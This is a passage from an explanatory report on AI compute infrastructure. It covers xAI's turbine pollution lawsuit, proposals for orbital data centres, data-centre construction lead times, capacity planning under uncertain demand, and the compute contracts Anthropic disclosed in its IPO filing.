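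At the rate Tom's Hardware uses, those months would be worth about $550 million in revenue for 150 megawatts. Its own estimate of $3–4 billion is what a full gigawatt would earn. xAI was also training its own models there, so much of the benefit was a faster start in the competition with other developers.

The speed led to a dispute over pollution. xAI ran as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said they had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*.

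For Colossus 2, xAI put the data centre in Memphis and the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. This made Mississippi, rather than Tennessee's Shelby County, responsible for the air permit. Mississippi regulators allowed turbines on trailers to run for up to 12 months without a permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile". In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the plant is late, so regulators let some of the temporary turbines run for another five months. The site had at least 27 turbines in April, 59 in July and 69 by October.

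The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, to stop xAI from running the turbines without permits. In June the US Justice Department joined the case and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the military depends on xAI's models. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. She wrote that she did "not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

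On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, rejecting the company's main argument that it didn't need permits. She hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law or whether the turbines must stop while the case continues. In August the company promised to replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, but this could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Unless the court orders the turbines to stop, xAI may be able to use them for most of the time it needs them before the case ends.

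The evidence on air quality is mainly the plaintiffs' estimates. They allege in their complaint that the first 27 turbines, with at least 495 megawatts of capacity, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The NAACP now says the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Both estimates assume that every turbine runs at full output all year, so actual emissions are probably lower. Neither estimate measures the pollution residents breathe, which also depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust and other sources of pollution.

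The estimates suggest that the early turbines emitted a lot of pollution for the electricity they generated. The complaint's figures imply about 0.36 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the rate for a well-controlled plant. By the same figures, the site would emit almost seven times the 250-ton limit. Even if the turbines ran only a fifth of the time, it would emit 340 tons a year.

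### Data centres in orbit

Google and SpaceX are both working on putting computers in space, which would avoid grid queues, gas pipelines and neighbours. On 1 October 2026 a SpaceX rocket launched the first prototype for Google's Project Suncatcher, a satellite that Google built with the Earth-imaging company Planet. It carries four of Google's TPUs to test how they cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Its solar panels supply about one kilowatt, less than a single Blackwell GPU can draw.

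In Google's long-term design, clusters of 81 satellites fly within a one-kilometre radius and exchange data by laser. Google plans to test the laser links with two more satellites in 2027.

SpaceX's plan is much larger. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, conditionally approved the company's Starmind network of up to one million satellites. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds are in orbit now. SpaceX says it could launch the first computing satellites as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

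The main attraction of putting data centres in orbit is sunlight. A satellite in the right orbit is almost always in the sun, so it needs few batteries and no fuel to supply its electricity. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre, so panels that turn 30% of it into electricity would need an area of about 2.5 square kilometres to supply a gigawatt.

Getting rid of the heat is harder. Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it:

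heat radiated per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is how well the surface radiates (0.9 for a good radiator), σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the temperature in kelvin. Each square metre of a flat radiator at 57°C (330 kelvin) sheds about 1,210 watts from its two sides combined. A gigawatt of computing would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators at that temperature, and somewhat more in practice because sunlight and the Earth warm them. At 27°C it would need 1.2 square kilometres. Hotter radiators can be smaller and lighter, but the chips have to run hotter too.

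Google estimates that space-based computing could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to roughly $200 per kilogram, compared with $1,500 to $2,900 now, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. For a rough calculation, suppose a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies and lasts five years. One gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes and cost $4 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, or $800 million a year. Electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground would cost about the same at $100 per megawatt-hour. At today's launch prices, the cost would be $6 billion to $12 billion a year, roughly as much as the 2025 rent for an entire gigawatt of computing on the ground.

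Even at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, power in orbit would only match the cost of power on Earth, before counting the cost of building the satellites. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI, which limits what free sunlight can save. A stronger argument for orbit is that it avoids permits and local opposition, which money can't easily remove on Earth. But orbital data centres need the same scarce accelerators as those on the ground, so they wouldn't help while chips are the constraint.

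Repairs are another disadvantage, because no technician is there to replace a failed GPU and the satellite has to carry spares or do without. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, 77% would still be working after five years. Radiation could raise the failure rate, although Google exposed its chips to the equivalent of a five-year dose in a laboratory before the launch. The prototype should give better evidence about the failure rate and the effect of radiation.

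SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would be much cheaper to run than data centres on the ground, but it hasn't demonstrated this at scale. The plan depends on Starship, the reusable rocket it is still testing. Amazon, which has a competing satellite network and so a commercial interest in opposing the plan, says that launching a million satellites could take centuries. The licence sets a very demanding schedule. SpaceX must have 100,000 satellites working by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

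If SpaceX started at the beginning of 2028, it would need to add almost 13,000 satellites a year to meet the 2035 deadline. Its entire Starlink network, the largest in orbit, has just over 11,000. To meet the later deadlines, SpaceX would need to add about 133,000 a year until November 2038, and then 250,000 a year until November 2040. SpaceX may not intend to launch that many. As Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026) explains, operators sometimes keep their options open by asking for more satellites than they need. Collisions are also a concern, and SpaceX must file a final plan for limiting debris before it can put any of the satellites above 600 kilometres.

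## Data-centre construction and buying capacity ahead of demand

A developer with a secure power supply still needs a data centre to use it in, and most take a year or more to build. Chips, buildings and power have different lead times (the time from ordering something to being able to use it). An AI company therefore has to decide how much capacity to buy well before it knows how much its customers will want.

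### From empty land to running chips

The developer first obtains land and permits. Contractors clear the site, lay foundations and put up the structure and roof. Electricians then install transformers, switchgear and backup batteries, while other crews fit the pumps, pipes and chillers. Engineers usually test these systems before any chips arrive, using electric heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the servers will. Finally, technicians bring in the racks, connect them to the coolant and the network, and check that thousands of GPUs can work together.

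| Stage | Approximate time | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 1–2 years for permits | Design, grid application, first equipment orders |
| Clearing, foundations and shell | 7–13 months | Factories make the transformers, chillers and chips |
| Electrical work, cooling, racks, network and testing | 5 months from finished roof | Construction of the next building |
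| Chips, from sale to use | 3 months | Final work on power and cooling |

The permit time comes from the data company S&P Global, which puts construction at 12 to 14 months. SynMax, which monitors building sites by satellite, uses a longer median of 18 months from land clearing to completion, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or more if power or cooling equipment is late. Subtracting those five months from the two construction times leaves 7 to 13 months for the site and shell. The last two rows of the table are Epoch's working assumptions, so a particular site could differ a lot.

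Many of these stages overlap. Developers can apply for permits before they have raised all the money, and order electrical equipment and chips before contractors start on the shell. On a large campus, the first building can open while others are still going up. But most interior work has to wait for the roof, and final testing needs both power and cooling, so one late transformer can delay the opening of an otherwise finished building.

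xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days, compared with one to two years for a typical project of its size, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025. xAI moved into an existing factory and brought its own generators, which let it skip two of the slowest steps. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began building in 2024 and aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts by 2026. The site's 824 megawatts of IT power in November would come to between 990 and 1,150 megawatts with cooling and losses, which is close to that target. Meta's Hyperion site, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a much longer schedule of four to five years.

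Many American projects will probably open later than their developers plan. The research company IIR Energy expected about 37 gigawatts of data centres to open in 2027, but on 4 August 2026 developers hadn't started clearing land for about 20 gigawatts of that. A project that started that day and took the median 18 months would finish in February 2028. SynMax therefore expects completions in 2027 to reach only the low 20s of gigawatts. Business Report calls access to electricity the biggest obstacle. Developers of roughly 600 gigawatts of proposed projects are still looking for power, while developers of only 183 gigawatts have signed agreements with utilities.

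A fall in construction doesn't necessarily mean weak demand. The property company CBRE found that North American capacity under construction fell nearly 6% in the year to late 2025, according to Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026). Only 1.4% of existing space was vacant, so developers weren't short of tenants. Total supply grew by 36%, so some of the fall probably came from projects finishing.

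Local opposition can lengthen permitting, which already often takes as long as construction. Business Report lists local moratoriums and growing community opposition among developers' difficulties in 2026. Such disputes can force a developer to start its applications again, as happened with Project Jupiter in New Mexico. There is less evidence on skilled labour. The shortage of boilermakers affects power plants more than data halls, and Epoch AI left the time needed to train workers out of its lead-time estimates. If electricians and pipefitters are also scarce, those estimates are too short.

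### Choosing capacity before demand is clear

Companies have to commit to power and buildings first, and can usually order chips later. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the wait for tens of thousands of GPUs was about half a year. Large buyers probably have to order earlier now, because SK Hynix has already settled its HBM volumes for 2027. Ordering earlier leaves them less time to check that the building and power are on schedule before they pay for chips.

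Suppose a company commits to a 100-megawatt site that will take 18 months to build, and orders its chips in month 12. The table shows two ways the plan could go wrong.

| Month | Power arrives six months late | Demand turns out 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company commits to 100 MW | The company commits to 100 MW |
| 12 | It orders chips for 100 MW | It orders chips for 100 MW, sees that it will need 150 MW and commits to a second site |
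| 18 | Chips and building are ready, but nothing runs | 100 MW runs and 50 MW is missing |
| 24 | Power arrives and 100 MW runs | 50 MW is still missing |
| 30 | 100 MW runs | The second site opens and 150 MW runs |

With late power, about 40,000 Blackwell GPUs sit unused for six months. If they cost $50,000 each, including their share of the servers and network, the company has spent $2 billion on them. If they lose a fifth of that price each year, they lose $200 million of value before doing any work. At the 2025 rent of about $11 billion per gigawatt per year, the company also misses $550 million of revenue. (These two losses overlap, because the rent is what would have paid for the chips' loss of value.)

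With higher demand, the company is short of 50 megawatts for a year. That also costs it $550 million of revenue, but it avoids $200 million in lost value because it hasn't yet bought the missing chips. If demand keeps growing while the second site is being built, the company will still be short of capacity when the site opens.

Idle chips may lose less value than this in 2026, because customers have been renewing contracts for old GPUs at higher prices. Missed revenue would then make up most of the loss.

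Anthropic was in something like the second case. In the filing for its stock market listing, it linked a rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). On that schedule, the company chose its capacity for the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue then grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, much faster than its compute, so revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

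Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. It can fill part of the gap by buying capacity at short notice, but that usually costs more per unit. It also warns that new hardware could arrive before the revenue to pay for it.

Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. An unsold paper wastes its cost, *c*. A paper too few loses the profit on a sale, *p* − *c*, where *p* is the price. The seller does best by ordering enough to meet demand with a probability of

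(*p* − *c*) ÷ *p*

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving customers, or $6.84 of revenue for each dollar spent. The formula then gives 85%, so Anthropic should buy enough serving capacity to meet demand in 85 out of 100 possible futures. For a landlord that earned only $1.25 for each dollar it spent on capacity, the formula would give 20%, so the landlord should build much more cautiously unless a customer had already promised to pay.

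The formula's 85% isn't a reliable target for buying compute. Anthropic's average revenue probably overstates what the next dollar of compute would earn, and a compute contract can last ten years, while a newspaper is worthless the next day. But a developer can use spare capacity for research, so it isn't entirely wasted. The calculation does explain why a developer with high margins would rather risk having too much compute than too little.

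### What Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet say they lack

Microsoft may have had idle chips and unmet demand at the same time, because chips can't be used to serve customers until they are plugged in. In October 2025, around the time Satya Nadella said the company might have chips it couldn't plug in, its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that demand still exceeded capacity, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Microsoft planned to raise its AI capacity by more than 80% within a year and roughly double its data centre footprint within two years.

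By April 2026 Microsoft had cut the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use by nearly 20% in its largest regions since the start of the year, and had opened its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin six weeks early. Hood said that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had beaten expectations because capacity arrived earlier in the quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. This is better evidence of a shortage than a general statement about strong demand, because if earlier capacity raised sales in the same quarter, capacity had been limiting them.

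In July Microsoft said that customers wanted more capacity than its data centres could supply and were using new AI capacity almost immediately (Hindustan Times, *Microsoft's $41B AI spending drives Azure growth and beats expectations*). Martin (2026) reports in *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* that Microsoft opened another 24 data centres in the quarter to September, despite late deliveries from the companies that rent GPUs to it, and that it expected Azure's growth to rise from 48% to between 49% and 50% in the following quarter.

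Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July that the company wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or, probably, in 2027, and he called the demand it already had for 2028 "striking" (Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). By October, customers had booked the capacity of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, for 2026 and most of 2027, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon earnings preview*.

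Jassy singled out one input, memory, whose higher price was the main reason Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan. The higher price doesn't necessarily mean that Amazon can't get memory. At the October results he said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which would come to about 2.25 million a year, and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

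At Alphabet's October results, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said she expected capital spending to rise significantly in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Google's cloud revenue had just doubled in a year. Neither fact shows which input is scarce, and Sundar Pichai's list from February was too broad to show it either. Google rents chips from SpaceX even though it designs its own chips and builds its own data centres, which is the best evidence that it is short of operating capacity.

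All three companies have reason to emphasise shortages, because investors are more likely to accept heavy spending if customers are waiting. Amazon in particular is building far ahead of its sales. AWS added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, while its sales grew 35%. Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech Research Group warns in Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026) that Amazon's margins could suffer if sales growth slows. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its revenue in two years.

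### Will longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would soon grow more slowly because larger expansions take longer to build. Nobody knows how much revenue a thousand times more compute would bring in, so investors are unlikely to fund it all at once. Epoch expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much revenue the resulting AI models bring in, and then decide on the next. Each expansion also requires inputs that take longer to obtain than those for the one before.

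| Main obstacle | A developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

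From these estimates, Epoch concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch's best guess was 2035.

Most of that five-year delay depends on how investors behave. If OpenAI kept increasing its orders 2.2-fold a year, and each tenfold increase added a year to the wait, its compute would reach a trillion dollars around 2032. The date slips to 2035 only if the delays compound, as they would if investors waited for each step to pay off before funding the next. The one-year delay per tenfold increase is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch uses eight months and says four is plausible. With four months, and no compounding, the date would be 2031.

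Epoch raised two main objections to its own argument but still expected a slowdown. Investors might learn to use better benchmarks to predict returns, without waiting for customers to use the finished model. Lead times might also shrink, as they did at Colossus, and governments or automated construction could shorten them further.

So far, the largest companies have kept committing to more capacity without waiting for returns, contrary to what the argument assumes. Amazon more than doubled its additions to AWS while sales grew by about a third, and Anthropic is signing contracts for capacity it will receive years from now. But investors may not tolerate this much longer. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September, and its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the day it reported those results.

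Epoch AI now finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, compared with two to three years in its 2025 table. But waits for turbines and transformers have lengthened, and TSMC's new factories still take years.

The record for computing capacity at the largest sites has been doubling every seven months, with no slowdown yet. But those sites reflect decisions from 2024 and 2025. If today's waits for power equipment and chip factories slow growth, the effect would appear mostly from 2028. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converted OpenAI's spending forecasts into computing capacity, and the result also implies slower growth from about that year. Spending forecasts can't show whether the cause would be longer lead times or a shortage of money. A developer could hide a slowdown for a while by moving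 compute from other work into training. Epoch thought this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

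## How compute contracts work: Anthropic's suppliers as an example

Anthropic has contracted for far more compute than it uses today, including some that its suppliers expect to deliver as late as 2031. If demand is lower than expected, its losses will depend on who owns the chips, when payment starts and whether it can end the contracts early. It disclosed many of these terms in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 and 10 November.

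### Five forms of contract

With on-demand rental, a customer rents accelerators from a cloud company when it needs them and pays by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. The customer can stop at any time, but it isn't guaranteed any chips when other customers want them too.

With reserved capacity, the customer books a set amount of computing for a fixed period, usually at a lower hourly price. Payment normally starts when the cloud company makes the chips available, and the customer pays for every hour it has booked, even if the chips sit idle.

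Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer promises to spend a minimum amount:

payment = max(minimum, price × use)

If a contract's minimum is $12 billion and the customer uses only $9 billion of computing, it owes another $3 billion, called a true-up. The customer has then paid a third more than the agreed price for the compute it used. Many reservations are also take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.

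An equipment lease covers only the machines. A finance company, or a new company set up for the purpose, buys the chips and rents them to the AI developer, which has to find a building and power for them. In a hosting arrangement, the developer buys the chips itself and pays a data centre operator to house and run them.

| Form | Owner of the chips | Who pays for a delay | Who pays if demand falls | Payment usually starts |
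|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Cloud company | Nobody has promised a date | Cloud company | With use |
| Reserved capacity | Cloud company | Mostly the cloud company | Customer, until the booking ends | When the chips are available |
| Take-or-pay | Cloud company | Mostly the cloud company | Customer, up to the minimum | As the cloud company delivers capacity |
| Equipment lease | Finance company | Customer, if the building or power is late | Customer, until the lease ends | When the chips arrive or start running |
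| Purchase with hosting | Customer | Customer, if the building or power is late | Customer | Around delivery for chips, later for hosting |

The table shows typical terms, and individual contracts differ. In every case it lists, when capacity is late, the customer also goes without it until it arrives, which can cost the customer more than any rent it saves.

### What a GPU-hour costs

Dividing a contract's value by its number of chips and its length in hours gives an hourly price per chip. At the late-2025 rent of $10–12 billion per gigawatt per year, a one-gigawatt site with 400,000 Blackwell GPUs earned between $2.85 and $3.42 per GPU-hour.

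Contracts from 2026 imply higher prices. In August the neocloud Nscale agreed to supply Anthropic with 460 megawatts of capacity for six years, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*. Anthropic will pay up to $44.6 billion, or about $16 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, a Blackwell GPU would cost about $4.60 an hour, or $3.85 if the 460 megawatts exclude power for cooling. Nscale will install newer chips, so the actual price per chip will differ. Google's June agreement with SpaceX works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour.

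These contracts and the higher renewal prices for old GPUs show that rents have risen, but not exactly how much, because the contracts cover different chips, periods and delivery dates.

A developer with older contracts avoids much of the increase. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, which would be about $11 billion per gigawatt per year if all 3.5 gigawatts had been running. Less was probably running, so the true average was somewhat higher. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute when demand exceeded its contracted capacity. Anthropic said that short-term compute currently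 costs much more than compute under long-term contracts.

### Anthropic's suppliers

Tom's Hardware compiled most of the terms below from the October prospectus. The Google and Microsoft amounts and Lambda's exit terms come from the 10 November amendment, as reported in TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | Anthropic's right to leave |
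|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on lease | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more in 2027 | Only after a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
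| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $47.2–49.2 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for any block of capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | If capacity is late or unreliable, or after a serious breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can now end $34.9 billion of it |
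| AMD | Instinct MI450 GPUs | Probably over $20 billion, with no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Under the Nscale contract, the supplier carries the risk of delay. The two companies divided the project into four blocks, and Anthropic starts paying for each block only after accepting it. If a block is too late, Anthropic can drop it and owe nothing more. Nscale has to spend heavily in advance. It expects to pay $10–10.5 billion for the first building and its power equipment, and $21–22 billion for the computers, according to Tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*. At most $14 billion of the contract's value would then remain to cover six years of electricity, staff and interest. The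 deal makes more financial sense for Nscale if it can rent out the campus again afterwards.

When Nscale updated its prospectus on 12 November, it had no binding commitments for the required financing, but it had already placed some orders that it can't cancel. It had reason to order early, because the contract excuses some delays caused by a general GPU shortage only if Nscale placed firm orders within an agreed period.

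*Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) reported in September on Lambda's six-year contract with Anthropic. The contract gave Lambda a deadline to lease a site. Lambda missed it, so either company can now cancel. Anthropic said it doesn't currently intend to, which is understandable because it might have to pay more for a replacement.

Broadcom's leases work differently because they go through a new company. Under a deal announced on 26 October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing this $63 billion company, which will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* explains that if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must make up any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding. For example, if $60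 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

Anthropic can also cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments by giving Broadcom convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the share price. Anthropic could therefore keep its chips through a bad year, at its shareholders' expense. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose money on both the guarantee and the notes.

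### Why the published totals differ

In September, Reuters reported from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. A month later, MarketWatch and Tom's Hardware each put the total at up to $807 billion. Readers can trace the difference using the September amounts in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the Reuters report.

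| What changed | Billions of dollars | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Six partners in the September draft | | 518 |
| Higher maximum for SpaceX | +36 | 554 |
| Higher minimum for Microsoft | +14 | 568 |
| Higher minimum for Google | +3 | 571 |
| Nscale and Lambda | +86 | 657 |
| Estimate for more TPUs in 2028–2031 | +125 to 150 | 782–807 |

About half of the increase is the estimate for future TPUs, which Anthropic will pay for only as suppliers make them available. Another $36 billion comes from raising the maximum on a contract that either side can cancel. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* therefore warns against reading the $807 billion as a fixed liability. Even the $518 billion figure combined minimums for the cloud companies with a maximum for SpaceX.

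A third total, $542–567 billion, adds the same TPU estimate to $417 billion of other commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. This is probably wrong, because Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchases on that date at about $55 billion, and the company signed most of its large contracts in 2026.

Anthropic left its own total blank in October, then gave it as $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The total is larger than the outside estimates even though it excludes the future TPUs, which would take it past $1 trillion. At the higher figures, the eight suppliers in the table still account for only about $668 billion, so roughly $233 billion must be for something else.

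Leases on buildings and power probably explain much of the rest. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). That is about twice the Broadcom rent. The lease payments run to 2045, while none of the contracts in the table with a stated end date lasts beyond 2036. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years.

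### The part Anthropic owes regardless of use

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to the three big cloud companies, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it must pay a combined $278.5 billion or more whether or not it uses the capacity. The Broadcom leases are also non-cancellable, and adding them brings the sum to about $440 billion, or 49% of the $900.9 billion.

The true amount is probably higher, because some of the building and power leases must be firm too. Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported on 2 November, $213.8 billion depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, a site or regulatory approval. The SpaceX and Nscale contracts and the cancellable part of Lambda's add up to $200 billion, so they could account for nearly all of that $213.8 billion. The other $682 billion had no such rights or conditions attached. Anthropic's firm commitments are therefore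 probably between $440 billion and $680 billion.

Even a firm minimum becomes payable only as the supplier delivers the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, stresses this for investors in the cloud companies, who may count the minimums as revenue already earned. Some of Microsoft's rented GPU capacity has been arriving late, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

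Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Roughly half of the $900.9 billion total is due after 2030, and nobody can confidently predict what compute will cost then or how much of it Anthropic will need.

### Why Anthropic uses several kinds of chip

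Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Using all four lets it buy whatever is available, and makes it harder for any one supplier to raise prices or cut it off. The mix also reflects who offered to fund the company. Google and Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spent much of the money on their clouds, The Indian Express reports.

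Anthropic has good reason to worry about depending on one supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute, own shares in it, resell its Claude models and develop competing ones, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own needs first during a shortage. They could also learn about its plans from how much compute it orders.

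Buying from four chip designers may give Anthropic a larger share of the chip supply, but it doesn't increase the total. All of the chips need memory and packaging, so Anthropic is still exposed to a shortage of either.

The engineering is expensive. Programmers have to write and tune the code for the heaviest calculations separately for each kind of chip, then check that a model behaves the same way on all of them. They have to redo much of this work when a chipmaker releases a new generation. Anthropic also built software that assigns jobs to chips across its different clouds. The company says this took years of significant investment, but gives no figure.

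A very large buyer can spread that cost over more compute. If the work takes 200 engineers who each cost $1 million a year, the total is $200 million, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual compute bill at its third-quarter rate. The work would pay for itself if it cut that bill by 1%. A developer that spends $200 million a year on compute would have to spend as much again on the engineers, so it is better off with one kind of chip.

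Less common chips are also harder to finance. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA says TPUs are riskier to lease out again than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer companies can use them. A lender that took the chips back from Anthropic might struggle to find another customer, which helps explain why the banks wanted Broadcom's guarantee.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on the big clouds by equipping data centres itself, a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. It leases or buys the chips, while partners find the land and power, provide the buildings and run the sites. Anthropic expects these sites to supply a growing share of its compute and to save money in the long run. Its capital spending has been small so far, at $482 million in the first half of 2026, because other companies own nearly everything it uses.

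The plan has separate contracts for the building and the chips, as IBTimes UK explains in *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. For example, the former cryptocurrency miner TeraWulf has leased out about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus for 20 years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Broadcom chip leases last five years, so Anthropic could install four successive generations of chips in one building and choose a different maker each time.

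The cloud company also takes over the job of making chips, buildings and power arrive together. If its chips are ready but it has no power to run them, it can't charge Anthropic. Under a direct lease, Anthropic could owe rent on chips it can't plug in. The 40,000 GPUs for a 100-megawatt site might cost $2 billion, so a five-year lease would cost at least $400 million a year. If rent began on delivery and the power came six months late, Anthropic would pay at least $200 million for chips it couldn't use.

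Anthropic is trying to reduce that risk by getting involved in construction. It has hired construction and supply-chain experts and is buying cooling systems in advance so operators can install the chips sooner. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had also agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), though Reuters couldn't verify this.

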